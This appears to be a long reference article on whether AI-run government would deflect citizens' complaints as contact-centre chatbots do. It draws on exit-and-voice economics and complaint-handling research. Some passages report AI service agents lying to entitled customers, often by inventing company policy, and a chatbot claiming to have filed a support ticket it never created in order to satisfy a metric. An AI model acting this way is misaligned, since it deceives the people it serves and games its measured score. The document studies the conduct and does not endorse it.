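# Limits of customer-service deflection as a model of optimizing government

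## The comparison and the argument it supports

Customer-service deflection is the practice of steering people with a complaint away from anyone who could resolve it. The term comes from companies' contact centres, where chatbots and automated phone lines now do much of the work. Some critics of government by artificial intelligence expect that a state run by AI systems to maximize measured results would deflect citizens' grievances in the same way.

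Two cases show the likeness. The first is a complaint in *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance. A bank customer disputed a transaction through the bank's chat service, where an agent promised to open a dispute and provisionally credit the money within 48 hours. Neither the credit nor the dispute appeared. A second agent confirmed that the first had opened nothing, made the same promise and could give no case number. The customer was soon explaining the problem to a third agent.

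David Smith, who lives in Massachusetts on permanent disability, received a letter saying his monthly food assistance would fall from about $250 to $31. He called the number on the letter and entered his Social Security number and birth year. A recording said call volume was too high to connect him, and the call disconnected. He says in Boston 25 News' *Thousands of calls for SNAP help go unanswered in Massachusetts* that he tried every day. It is unclear whether the cut was a mistake, and he couldn't reach anyone who could check. In Britain, the tax authority, HMRC, did make mistakes. It suspended Child Benefit without warning for over 8,000 eligible claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

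The bank customer can move to another bank. Smith has no second agency to apply to.

### Deflection and its neighbours

Deflection here means handling a complaint so that it ends, or never reaches anyone who can fix the problem, while the problem stays unsolved. It can happen without lies or bad intent, as when a phone line hangs up on callers.

Self-service differs from deflection because the problem gets solved, only without staff, but the same channel can be self-service for one household and deflection for another. A household with a wrong energy bill can often correct it online in under an hour by sending a meter reading. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* cites research by the charity Citizens Advice showing that the same correction can take up to six weeks for someone without reliable internet access. Among people who dealt with essential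 services without access to a human adviser, 14 per cent gave up.

A refusal is an open no, given with a reason, that the person can appeal. Organizations have to refuse some claims, and a low payout rate alone proves nothing. A refusal based on an invented rule is harder to classify, because it works as deflection when the customer believes the rule and sees nothing to appeal. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of AI service agents that lie to customers, 82 to 96 per cent of the lies outside debt collection involved an invented company policy.

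Redress means correcting the problem behind a complaint or compensating the person for it, so sympathy and patience don't count. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates complaint conversations, distinguishes keeping a customer engaged from moving the complaint towards a resolution. An agent can keep a customer engaged for many turns without making progress on the complaint.

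### What contact centres count

The customer-service industry uses "deflection" more loosely. Decagon's *Deflection rate*, a page from a company that sells AI service agents, defines the deflection rate as the share of all contact attempts, in any channel, that never reach a human agent. The containment rate is the share of contacts entering one channel, such as a chatbot, that stay there. Both rates count these contacts whether or not the customer's problem was solved.

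| Measure | What goes into it | Effect of a caller who gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | Share of all contact attempts that never reach a person | Raises it |
| Containment rate | Share of contacts in one channel that stay there | Raises it |
| Handling time | Average length of a contact | Shortens it, if the caller gives up early |
| Satisfaction score | Ratings that customers give after a contact | Lowers it, or leaves no trace if the caller skips the survey |
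| First-contact resolution | Share of problems solved at the first attempt | Lowers it, provided that someone checks |

Companies track containment because it saves money. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) quotes a consultancy's estimate that a containment rate of 25 per cent saved one organization more than $13 million over three years. But UJET's *Self service AI metrics deflection rate vs resolution rate* acknowledges that a customer who hangs up without an answer counts as a successful deflection. Parloa's *What is containment rate in a contact center?* points out that if the customer calls back, one unsolved problem can count as two contained contacts unless the firm tracks callbacks. The arithmetic is right, although UJET and Parloa both sell contact-centre software and have an interest in making their customers distrust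 the old figures.

The other measures are also incomplete. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which customers gave lower ratings to chats that an AI agent handled alone, probably because of how it communicated rather than a failure to resolve the issue. When a question was beyond the AI agent and a human stepped in, the human could on average make up for the shortfall, but this took additional time, so a manager who looked only at handling time would have judged the intervention a loss.

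Even the number of people who give up depends on where the counting starts. AWS's *Metrics definitions*, the documentation for a widely sold contact-centre product, treats a contact as abandoned when the customer disconnects while waiting in the queue. Smith never reached a queue, so his calls would not count as abandoned. The Massachusetts agency does publish a separate count of calls that end with the high-volume message, and reporters learned from it that there were thousands of them.

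### Metric-driven AI rule

Metric-driven AI rule is a hypothetical government in which AI systems choose policy or run administration to optimize measured outcomes such as satisfaction scores or complaint counts. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) distinguishes algorithmic government, where software supports or automates public decisions under human oversight, from government by algorithms, where software takes over much of the decision-making.

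Governments now use AI mostly for tasks that don't involve setting policy. Britain's GOV.UK Chat explains official guidance. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that some British councils use AI to summarize information and draft letters. The German Marshall Fund's *AI, Get Me a Human!* (2026) reports that New Orleans plans to have AI answer its city-services line.

The critics object to more than bad service. Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that an algorithm governs people when it allocates welfare or determines legal status, and that such power needs their authorization. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) takes the milder position that algorithms should assist political decision-makers but never replace them.

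*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers but rejects the argument that a government might represent people better by reading their wishes from data and open comments, since majority voting is a rough instrument whose result depends on the procedure. The paper's objection is that legitimacy rests on informed consent, which people cannot give to a process they are unable to interpret. In *AI in Government*, on the blog Schneier on Security (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders defend a more modest role for AI, in which it speeds up disability decisions and translates public services, subject to elected leaders, independent inspectors and the law.

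### Exit and voice

The vocabulary for comparing customers with citizens comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving in response to bad treatment, and voice means complaining, protesting or organizing for change. A person who cannot leave a provider without undue hardship is captive. A firm's churn is the rate at which its customers leave.

Although Hirschman's subtitle names *Firms, Organizations, and States*, most of the book dealt with consumers and its implications for the state were not clear, according to *The Essential Hirschman*, a later collection of his work. Political scientists have since tried to work out those implications. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly decision that an organization's leaders can prevent by choosing a better policy. Voice, in this model, is a capacity to take part in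 setting policy. It is also costly, and it gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. Filing complaints does not by itself amount to voice in this sense.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the comparison becomes an argument:

1. When an organization's score depends on complaints and handling cost, it deflects wherever that is cheaper than redress.
2. The score of metric-driven AI rule would depend on the same things.
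3. So metric-driven AI rule would deflect.
4. Firms that deflect risk losing customers.
5. States do not lose citizens.
6. So the state's case is worse.

Step 1 has decent support as an account of incentives. Dukes and Zhu's *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019) presents a mathematical model of a tiered call centre, where first-level agents have little authority to pay and a customer who wants more must go to the trouble of reaching a manager. Some customers won't bother, and the firm keeps the money. Their *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) describes a call centre in India that barred its first-level agents from giving refunds and told anyone who insisted to ring the American headquarters in business hours. Firms also save on staff, by about $0.70 for each contact that a chatbot handles, according to the CFPB's study.

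This evidence has limits. Dukes and Zhu did not measure service across industries, as Zhu acknowledges in the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*. Hassle also has a legitimate use in their model, because it deters people with false claims. The mechanism depends on complaining being tiresome, and AI is making it less so. A caseworker for a British member of parliament says in the TechRadar article that half the emails her office receives are written at least partly with AI. Automation also doesn't have to mean deflection. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models a chatbot that must pass customers to a human expert when it fails to resolve their requests, so the firm saves money only on the problems the chatbot solves.

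AI agents might themselves go along with deflecting people. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* reports that a chatbot on Facebook gave a user a case number for a support ticket it had never created. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, called this "a fully valid solution under the metric that it's optimizing for", which was user satisfaction.

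The 2026 study of lying service agents tested the question more systematically. Eighteen language models handled cases in eight domains, including billing disputes and health-insurance claims. Each model first answered a neutral question, which confirmed that it knew what the customer was entitled to. It then dealt with a simulated customer under a private prompt that described the company's interest and didn't mention lying. On average, the models made false claims to entitled customers in about a quarter of conversations, but the rate varied widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in more than half of its conversations, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made none. GPT-5.5 made none even when explicitly ordered to deny the entitlement. Only some agents deflect when given the same incentive, so the choice of system matters as well as the score. The study did not test how real customers would have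 fared.

Step 2 is the weakest of the premises about AI. Governments already justify automation by the calls it saves. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, which announced GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, notes that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and suggests that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions. But Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* adds that the tool does not aim to replace the phone lines, and a government could equally score its systems on problems solved. A falling complaint count can mean that fewer things go wrong or that fewer people get through, and the argument needs a government that cannot tell these apart or prefers not to.

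Even given steps 1 and 2, step 3 does not quite follow. Step 1 applies only where deflection is cheaper than redress, and someone has to show that this is true for a state. Wrongly stopping a benefit may lead to homelessness or debt that the same treasury has to pay for, whereas a bank that loses a customer never pays those costs. An AI system would count them if its score were broad enough, but not if it were scored on a single helpline.

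### Disciplines that firms lack

Steps 4 and 5 combine two effects of leaving. A customer who leaves punishes the firm and escapes the bad service, while a captive citizen can do neither. But some people whom firms deflect can't leave either. Another complaint in the CFPB's study came from a person who had received a debt notice from a company with which they had no account. The company's chat service kept sending them to a login page, and because they weren't a customer, they had no business to take elsewhere. Firms with few competitors may also find it profitable to let angry customers go.

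The larger gap is between step 5 and step 6. "Worse" follows only if nothing else restrains the state, and the obvious rival premise is that states face constraints that firms do not face in the same form: elections, courts, public auditors and, at the extreme, revolt. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that, after the Child Benefit suspensions, a committee of MPs called HMRC's approach "cavalier", and HMRC's head apologized and restored a check that the agency had dropped. The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* reports that Belgian federal departments have had to offer a telephone line, a postal address and a physical counter since the start of 2026. But the constraints on states and firms overlap considerably. The same article describes a joint warning from 28 Belgian ombudsman services, and 60 per cent of the questions and complaints they received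 last year concerned businesses.

The analogy can therefore understate or overstate the harm to claimants. If an AI-run benefits office closes valid claims and elections are decided on other issues, its claimants are worse off than a bank's customers, because the office faces no equivalent of the business a bank loses when customers leave. If an auditor with access to the files samples closed claims each month and a court can order back payment, the claimants still cannot go elsewhere, but they may be better off than the customers of a bank that loses little when they leave.

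A government also differs from a firm in that it partly determines which of the two its country gets. A firm cannot dismiss its competitors, but the Trump administration fired inspectors general in 2025. Schneier and Sanders record those firings, though they rest their hopes for AI in government on independent inspectors.

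## When losing customers punishes a firm for ignoring complaints

A company that deflects a complaint saves money now but may lose money later if the customer leaves. Two steps of the argument depend on how the savings compare with the loss: step 1, that organizations deflect wherever this is cheaper than redress, and step 4, that firms that do so risk losing customers.

### The break-even condition

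Deflecting a valid grievance pays when

*r > pV + qF*

Here *r* is what the firm saves by withholding redress, *p* is how much withholding it raises the chance that the customer leaves, *V* is the profit the firm loses if she leaves, *q* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size. The condition is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the economic literature.

Suppose a firm owes a customer $40, expects to earn $300 from her in future and faces no penalty for deflecting her complaint. If deflecting it makes her 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss is $60, so paying her the $40 is cheaper. If it makes her only 5 points more likely to leave, the expected loss is $15 and the firm gains $25 by deflecting her. The two options cost the firm the same when the increase is about 13 points.

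Losing customers punishes a firm for ignoring complaints only to the extent that ignoring a complaint makes the customer more likely to leave. Customers who would leave even after a prompt refund, or stay whatever happened, give the firm no reason to pay. A firm whose customers leave mostly for lower prices can therefore have high churn and still face little pressure over complaints.

Deflection usually saves a company staff time as well as the refund. According to Fortune (2024), companies put cheaper tiers of service first because an employee with authority to issue refunds costs more than an automated system. Adding $10 of staff time to the $40 refund raises the tipping point from 13 to 17 points. The condition also does not count some losses from deflection, such as the business lost when an angry customer warns her friends.

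Firms don't always weigh the lost customer against the saved refund, either. A contact-centre manager whose bonus depends on cost per contact sees the saved refund in this month's accounts. The lost customer shows up months later, if at all, as slightly lower sales in another department. Such a firm can deflect customers even when this loses it money. Step 1 still holds, because it refers to the organization's score and the manager responds to that score. Step 4 is weaker, because losing a customer changes how a firm handles complaints only if somebody there connects the two.

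### Complaint handling as a defence of market share

Claes Fornell and Birger Wernerfelt made the classic case for compensating customers who complain in *Defensive Marketing Strategy by Customer Complaint Management* (1987). A firm can hold its market share by advertising for new customers or by keeping the ones it has, and compensation helps to keep them. In their analysis, the saving on advertising can justify the compensation even when it exceeds the profit margin on the product. A shop that earns $10 on a kettle and refunds $40 for a faulty one loses money on that sale, but it still comes out ahead if the refund keeps a customer who would have cost $80 in advertising to replace. *A Model for Customer Complaint Management* (Fornell and Wernerfelt, 1988) extended the analysis to monopolies and to markets with a few large firms, and derived a formula for the market share that a firm can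 gain by managing complaints.

Fornell and Wernerfelt also expected a firm to make complaining easier when it has trouble observing its own failures, as Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman note in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017). Most unhappy customers don't complain. They more commonly switch brands or stop buying, especially where competition is intense, according to a text adapted from Fornell's book by CFI Group (2018), a consultancy he founded. A falling complaint count may therefore mean that more customers are leaving without complaining.

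*Turning Complaining Customers into Loyal Customers* (Morgeson, Hult and colleagues, 2020) measures how strongly good complaint handling is associated with loyalty. It uses survey responses from 2005 to 2014 from 35,597 people who had complained to large firms in the United States. Each person rated from 1 to 10 how well the firm had handled the complaint and how likely they were to buy from it again. Complainers' likelihood of buying again averaged 6.19, compared with 8.05 among all the customers surveyed.

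Each extra point for complaint handling was associated with about 0.23 more points on the repurchase scale. The average handling score was 6.31, so raising it to a perfect 10 would be associated with a gain of about 0.8 points, a little under half the gap between complainers and customers in general. The real effect could be larger, because the analysis holds overall satisfaction fixed and good handling presumably improves satisfaction. It could also be smaller, because people who like a company may rate everything about it more kindly.

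Competition affected the link between complaint handling and loyalty in the direction that step 4 requires. The link was 12.3 per cent weaker in industries one standard deviation above average concentration than in those one standard deviation below. It was also weaker for manufactured goods than for services, and weaker for necessities than for luxuries, whose buyers can more easily go elsewhere or do without.

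These results don't extend to customers with no alternative. The concentrated and competitive industries in that comparison differed by only 0.02 on an index that equals 1 for a monopoly. Morgeson and colleagues also dropped the two sectors most like a government office before the analysis: energy utilities, whose many regional monopolies supplied a disproportionate number of interviews, and public administration, where the survey had changed partway through. The survey also recorded only what people intended to do, and someone who gives her internet provider a 2 out of 10 for likely repurchase may still be paying it a year later.

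Inviting complaints and then failing to resolve them may be worse for a firm than not inviting them. In the 1970s, the first edition of a long-running American survey found that even dissatisfied complainers were more loyal than people who hadn't complained, which led companies to invest heavily in soliciting complaints. By the time of Arizona State University's *2020 Customer Rage Study* (2020), dissatisfied complainers were 22 percentage points less loyal than non-complainers. Part of that gap may exist because people with worse problems are more likely to complain. But loyalty rose only when the firm resolved the complaint satisfactorily, so a sympathetic reply that changes nothing is unlikely to protect the firm's sales.

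This doesn't give a firm reason to treat every customer well. The American Marketing Association's *Learning to Love Your Complaining Customers* (2020), which summarizes the survey research for managers, concludes that a customer is "right" only if the firm gains by keeping her, and that some complainers cost too much to keep. How well the threat of leaving protects a customer depends on her future spending. Someone who buys one cheap flight every three years has little protection, however good her complaint.

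### How hassle becomes profitable

A firm can pay some complainers rather than all or none. In the tiered call centre that Dukes and Zhu modelled, customers sort themselves, because each goes on to a manager only if the extra redress is worth more to her than the hassle.

Suppose one customer has lost $15 and another has lost $60. A first-level agent can offer $5, a manager can cover the full loss, and each customer would pay $20 to avoid the trouble of reaching the manager. The customer with the small loss accepts the $5 because the manager would give her only $10 more. The customer with the large loss would get $55 more, so she asks for the manager. The firm pays out $65 instead of the $75 it would pay if both reached a manager, and its managers handle one call instead of two. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* attributes the higher profit to this screening of less severe claims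 and to the screening of false ones.

The profit depends on customers finding the complaint process burdensome enough. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) presents an earlier version of the model, in which the firm gives first-level agents more authority over expensive products and larger hassle costs also lead to higher prices and profits. Customers who dislike complaining may therefore both forgo refunds and pay higher prices.

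Software lets a firm sort customers more finely. In The Conversation's *Why bad customer service won't improve anytime soon*, Dukes and Zhu describe systems that monitor the tone and pace of a caller's voice. If a caller sounds angry enough that she may take her business elsewhere, the system transfers her to a more experienced agent. The software in effect estimates the break-even condition's *p* for each caller, and the firm saves its better service for those with a high *p*. Two customers with the same faulty product can then get different treatment because one sounded angrier.

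Some groups of customers are more likely to stay quiet. Dukes and Zhu note that older people generally find online complaint processes harder, and that African American and Latino customers are less inclined to complain than college-educated white customers. Sorting customers by anger may also hurt the firm. Many dissatisfied people leave without complaining, so a calm voice is poor evidence that the caller will stay.

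Dukes and Zhu expect more tiering where competition is weak. Their example in *Why is customer service so bad?* is United Airlines, which remained highly profitable and lost no noticeable market share after people around the world watched a video of a passenger being violently removed from one of its flights in 2017. Morgeson and colleagues cite the same incident as proof that bad service is expensive, because it cost the airline billions of dollars in market value. Both can be right, because a company's market value can fall when investors fear that customers will leave, even if few of them do.

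Conversely, firms that rely on keeping customers for years use less tiering and give more opportunities for redress, Zhu told the University of Minnesota, though they probably charge more to cover the cost. In the Star Tribune, he cited Amazon as a company that spent heavily on service while building market share, and he expected the service to decline once the company shifted its focus to profit.

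There is less evidence that tiering is linked to weak competition than that tiering exists. Dukes and Zhu examined the incentives inside more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and interviewed call-centre managers. That is enough to establish how a tiered centre works, but not that such centres are more common where firms have few rivals.

### What market power does to complaints

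Weak competition lowers *p*, because customers with no better option are more likely to stay. But it can also raise *V*, because a firm with few rivals charges more and so earns more from each customer it keeps. Hirschman argued that being able to leave easily makes customers less inclined to complain, even though it gives their complaints more weight.

Gans and colleagues tried to settle the question with a model. A customer buys one unit in each period, and there is a chance *s* that it disappoints her. Complaining costs her *C* in effort. The firm can then make a concession worth *B*, such as a refund, and if it makes none, she leaves for good. The complaint works if

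*δm / (1 − δ(1 − s)) ≥ B ≥ C*

where *m* is the price less the cost of supply, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. The left-hand inequality requires that the customer's future business be worth more to the firm than the concession. The right-hand one requires that the concession be worth the trouble of complaining.

With *δ* at 0.95 and a 5 per cent chance of disappointment, a firm that earns a margin of $10 per period would concede up to about $97 to keep a customer, and one that earns $2 would concede up to about $19. If complaining costs the customer $25 in effort, only the high-margin firm would concede enough to make complaining worthwhile, so the low-margin firm's unhappy customers have no reason to complain.

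As rivals multiply, the margin left after concessions falls to nothing and no firm will pay to keep anyone. The model can also break down under pure monopoly, where the customer who storms off has to come "crawling back" and the firm knows it. Complaints have the best prospects somewhere between these extremes. The break-even condition gives the same pattern, as these invented figures show for a complaint that would cost $40 to put right and carries no penalty:

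| Situation | Added chance of leaving | Profit at stake | Expected loss | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals, healthy margins | 20% | $300 | $60 | Redress |
| Many rivals, very thin margins | 50% | $50 | $25 | Deflection |
| Dominant firm, high margins | 5% | $900 | $45 | Redress |
| Dominant firm, ordinary margins | 5% | $300 | $15 | Deflection |

The model of Gans and colleagues gives a more hopeful view of dominant firms partly because it assumes that customers always leave when a complaint fails, provided at least one rival exists. Under that assumption, a growing market share raises *V* without lowering *p*. For a real dominant firm, a growing share may change both.

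To test the model, Gans and colleagues collected about 3.9 million tweets to or about seven US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. Their main analysis used tweets from people whose profiles named a city with a major airport. For each airline, city and day, they compared the number of tweets with the number of flights that were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late. They also compared airlines in the same city on the same day, which removed the effect of weather that affected all of them equally.

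Airlines received more tweets when they performed worse, although the average effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in delays and cancellations went with 0.078 standard deviations more tweets. Complaints rose more where the airline would be harder to avoid. Compared with cities where the airline had a small share of flights, the response was about 85 per cent larger where it operated between 30 and 50 per cent of flights, and more than twice as large where it operated over half.

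The airlines publicly answered 21.4 per cent of the tweets, and 34.7 per cent of those that mentioned the airline's Twitter handle. They were more likely to answer people from cities where the airline operated over 30 per cent of flights, and people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. This fits the idea that firms respond to their most valuable customers.

However, a reply isn't necessarily redress. An apology counts as an answer in these data whether or not the airline also rebooks the passenger, and the researchers couldn't observe compensation arranged by email. A commentator raised a larger doubt in discussion slides published by the FTC (2016), the American competition regulator. The commentator said that the results show bad performance and market power lead to more voice, but asked whether voice disciplines the airline. Step 4 depends on the answer, which can't be found by counting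 tweets and replies.

Research on telephone companies is similarly hard to interpret. Beard, Macher and Mayo (2015), discussed by Gans and colleagues, found fewer complaints to the American communications regulator in more competitive markets, after allowing for how good customers thought the service was. Competitive firms may settle complaints before the regulator hears of them, or their unhappy customers may just leave.

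Supermarkets provide firmer evidence that the fear of losing customers improves service. David Matsa's *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011) used data gathered for the American consumer price index to measure how often products were missing from shelves. It found that competition from Walmart reduced these shortages at large chains by about a third. The result may not extend to complaint handling, because shoppers notice an empty shelf at once and can go to another shop the next week, but learn how a shop handles a disputed refund only when they have one.

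### Why leaving can fail in competitive markets

People choose a bank or an airline before they know how it will treat them when something goes wrong. Competition may not expose bad complaint handling, even though a rival could advertise its own better record. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson suggest why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). In their model, firms sell a basic product cheaply and make their money on an expensive extra that inattentive buyers overlook, such as printer ink or a hotel minibar. A rival that exposes this pricing gains little, because the customers it educates can stay with their current hotel, take the cheap room and avoid the minibar.

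Complaint handling partly resembles the minibar case. A firm that saves on refunds can charge lower prices, and buyers compare prices. A customer who knows how to get through to a manager gets both the low price and her refund, at the expense of customers who give up, so learning about the firm's habits won't necessarily make her leave. But a guest can always avoid the minibar, whereas even a well-informed customer can't be sure of avoiding a faulty product or a long phone queue. Online reviews also reveal some of what a seller would prefer to hide.

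When customers do learn from bad experience, they may punish the wrong party. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), another study that Gans and colleagues describe, found that buyers who had a worse experience on eBay were less likely to buy on the platform again. The seller responsible bears only a fraction of the loss, and the rest falls on eBay and the honest sellers those buyers might have bought from.

Switching costs reduce *p* even for customers who know exactly how badly they have been treated. Changing banks means redirecting a salary and a list of regular payments. If a customer values the time this takes at $100, a single $40 grievance won't make her switch unless she expects more of them. Frequent-flyer schemes make a traveller more valuable to the airline, which gives it a reason to answer her complaint, but they also make her more reluctant to leave, which makes it safer for the airline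 to ignore her.

Hirschman described another way for exit to fail, under the heading "competition as collusive behavior". If all the firms in a market have the same fault, each loses its unhappy customers to the others and picks up theirs. For example, if two phone companies each lose 10,000 customers a year to the other, neither company's sales fall, and the customers keep switching in search of a better company that doesn't exist. This can happen without any agreement between the firms. Hirschman thought that such customers might do better without the appearance of choice, because they would then put their energy into pressing one supplier to improve.

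The flaw in this argument is that the other company's unhappy customers arrive however a firm treats its own, so a firm that improved its complaint handling could keep its existing customers and gain the new ones too. The expected loss *pV* from deflecting any one customer is unchanged. Hirschman's mechanism therefore applies best to firms that notice trouble only when total sales fall. The mechanism can't arise in Gans and colleagues' model, where a firm that loses a customer can't attract another. It could still be common, since total sales are easier to track than individual customers' reasons for leaving.

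Step 4 is therefore true of firms that are hurt by losing customers, and whose customers can recognize bad treatment and leave without much trouble. Step 6, the claim that the state is worse than a firm, implicitly compares the state with that kind of firm. A household choosing between two broadband suppliers with equally bad helplines can't escape bad service by switching, so its position is closer to a benefit claimant's than the argument suggests.

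### Automated support, courts and the right to a person

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that automated its customer service and then partly reversed the change. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that giving too much weight to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human, but kept the assistant for much of the work.

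If the threat of losing customers pushes firms to fix poor service, we would expect Klarna's reversal, since a shopper at an online checkout can usually pay another way. But Siemiatkowski explained the reversal in terms of quality and didn't say how many customers Klarna had lost or feared losing. A company may also restore human agents because it cares about its reputation with retailers or investors. The case shows that a firm can find it has automated too much, but not whether losing customers led Klarna to that conclusion.

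Firms answer to courts as well as customers, which is why the condition includes *qF*. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy ruled this out, and it refused him the discount. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

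The ruling stops a company from disowning what its chatbot tells people, but it is a weak financial deterrent. The damages roughly matched the discount that Moffatt had expected, so *F* was only a little larger than *r*. If one in ten customers in his position went to a tribunal and won, an airline that turned them all away would still keep most of the money. When a firm loses no customers by refusing claims, a penalty has to exceed the saving divided by the chance of having to pay in order to deter it. For a $40 saving and a 2 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed $2,000. Individual claims rarely reach such multiples, although bad publicity and legal costs add to the firm's losses. A regulator that can penalize a supplier for thousands of cases at once is a stronger deterrent.

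Legislators can also limit the hassle directly. In December 2025, Spain passed a customer-service law that covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, and gave them a year to adapt. The law entitles callers to speak to a person and requires companies to answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average. It also sets a deadline for handling complaints, which makes stalling riskier.

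These rules make it easier to reach an agent, but they don't increase how much the agent is allowed to pay customers. The first-level staff at the Indian call centre in Dukes and Zhu's research were already human, but they could not issue refunds, and answering every call within three minutes would not have changed that.

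## In what sense citizens are captive

Step 5 of the argument, that states do not lose citizens, is false as written, because people emigrate. A more defensible version is that citizens are captive. Whether they are depends on what they want to leave, because a country, a town and a single public service are not equally hard to leave. Voters can also remove the politicians in charge without moving.

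### Leaving the country

About 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, were international migrants in 2024, according to UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025). The number has nearly doubled from 154 million in 1990, but the world's population has grown too. The International Organization for Migration calls the share "broadly stable at around 3 percent over time" in its *World Migration Report 2026*, as Rudaw reported.

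Even 3.7 per cent overstates how readily people leave. A firm's churn is usually a yearly rate, whereas the UN counts everyone who lives abroad, however long ago they moved. Most migrants also move for work, family or safety. Hardly anyone emigrates over a lost benefit claim, because emigrating may mean giving up a job, a home and a language.

A citizen who wants to leave also needs another state's permission to settle there. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country but no general right to settle in another. Banks compete for new customers, while states commonly turn away applicants who are likely to need public support. The people who depend most on a benefits office are therefore among the least able to move abroad. Some states also impose obligations on citizens who have left. The United States, for example, taxes its citizens wherever they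 live.

Not every departure hurts the state. When a person emigrates, the state loses the tax she would have paid, less the cost of the services she would have used. This is the nearest equivalent of *V*, the profit lost with a departing customer. It is a large positive sum for a surgeon in her thirties. For David Smith, who lives on permanent disability benefits, it is probably negative, meaning the treasury would save money if he emigrated. The prospect of losing him gives the state no financial reason to correct a mistake in his case.

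Emigration has nevertheless forced some governments to act. In 1778, the French statesman Turgot predicted that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, notes that Turgot treated the state like a firm that improves when its customers leave. He describes two cases where heavy emigration alarmed a government. In the late 1950s, about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents left each year. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted, without opposition, a national economic plan to prevent it. Fewer people left in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open whether the plan worked or Britain had fewer jobs to offer. East Germany lost people to West Germany on a similar scale, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall.

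Ireland came to see losing 1.5 per cent of its population a year to emigration as a threat to its existence, while few companies would panic at losing customers at that rate. In that respect, states are more sensitive to exit than firms are. But a state can also post guards to stop people leaving, as East Germany did, whereas a phone company can charge a termination fee but can't physically hold its customers. Hirschman concludes that no state could survive if citizens could leave with almost no difficulty and did so whenever they were dissatisfied. Any state therefore holds its citizens captive to some degree, whether people or machines run it.

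Money can leave a country more easily than people can. Montesquieu thought that the bill of exchange had made rulers govern more wisely, because merchants could now move their wealth abroad without trace and rulers could no longer seize it at will. Adam Smith described the owner of movable capital as "properly a citizen of the world". Hirschman accepts that capital flight can restrain an arbitrary ruler but notes that the owners of capital also use it to block taxes on the rich and other social reforms. In both cases, the government learns what worries people with capital, who are unlikely to be worried about a wrongly stopped food benefit.

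### Moving to another town

People can move within a country without a visa, and economists have a well-known argument that such moves can discipline local government. The argument began as an answer to a puzzle about public goods such as parks and policing. If a town asks residents how much they would pay for a park, each has a reason to understate the amount and then enjoy the park anyway. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. Each town offers a package of services and taxes, and a household picks a town much as a shopper picks a product.

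Tiebout's model needs seven assumptions. The right-hand column below considers how well each one fits a resident with a grievance.

| Assumption | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| People are fully mobile | Poorly: moving costs money, and those with least can move least |
| They know how towns' taxes and services differ | Partly: tax rates are public, but how an office treats a disputed claim usually isn't |
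| There are many towns to choose from | Well near large cities, but not at all for a national agency |
| Jobs don't limit where people live, as if everyone lived on dividends | Poorly for most workers, better for pensioners |
| One town's services don't affect its neighbours | Poorly for policing and pollution |
| Each package of services has a population at which it costs least per resident | Plausibly, where something such as a beach can't grow |
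| Towns below that size attract residents, and towns above it shed them | Partly: new suburbs do recruit, but zoning also keeps people out |

Tiebout called the model extreme and acknowledged that people are neither perfectly mobile nor perfectly informed. He treated the cost of moving as a cost of registering demand, and accepted that a higher cost makes the result worse. He argued that private markets have the same flaw, since shopping also takes time and money. The comparison works for a family that is moving anyway and can choose between suburbs, but much less well for someone who would have to move because of a dispute with a government office.

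In this model, each town's pattern of services is fixed and residents choose among the towns, so a resident whose claim goes missing can only move, not complain. Smith, who lives in Massachusetts, could reach a different food-assistance agency by moving to New Hampshire, because each state administers the federal programme for its own residents. If the move cost $3,000, which he would need up front, recovering the missing $219 a month would repay him in about 14 months, assuming the new agency got his case right.

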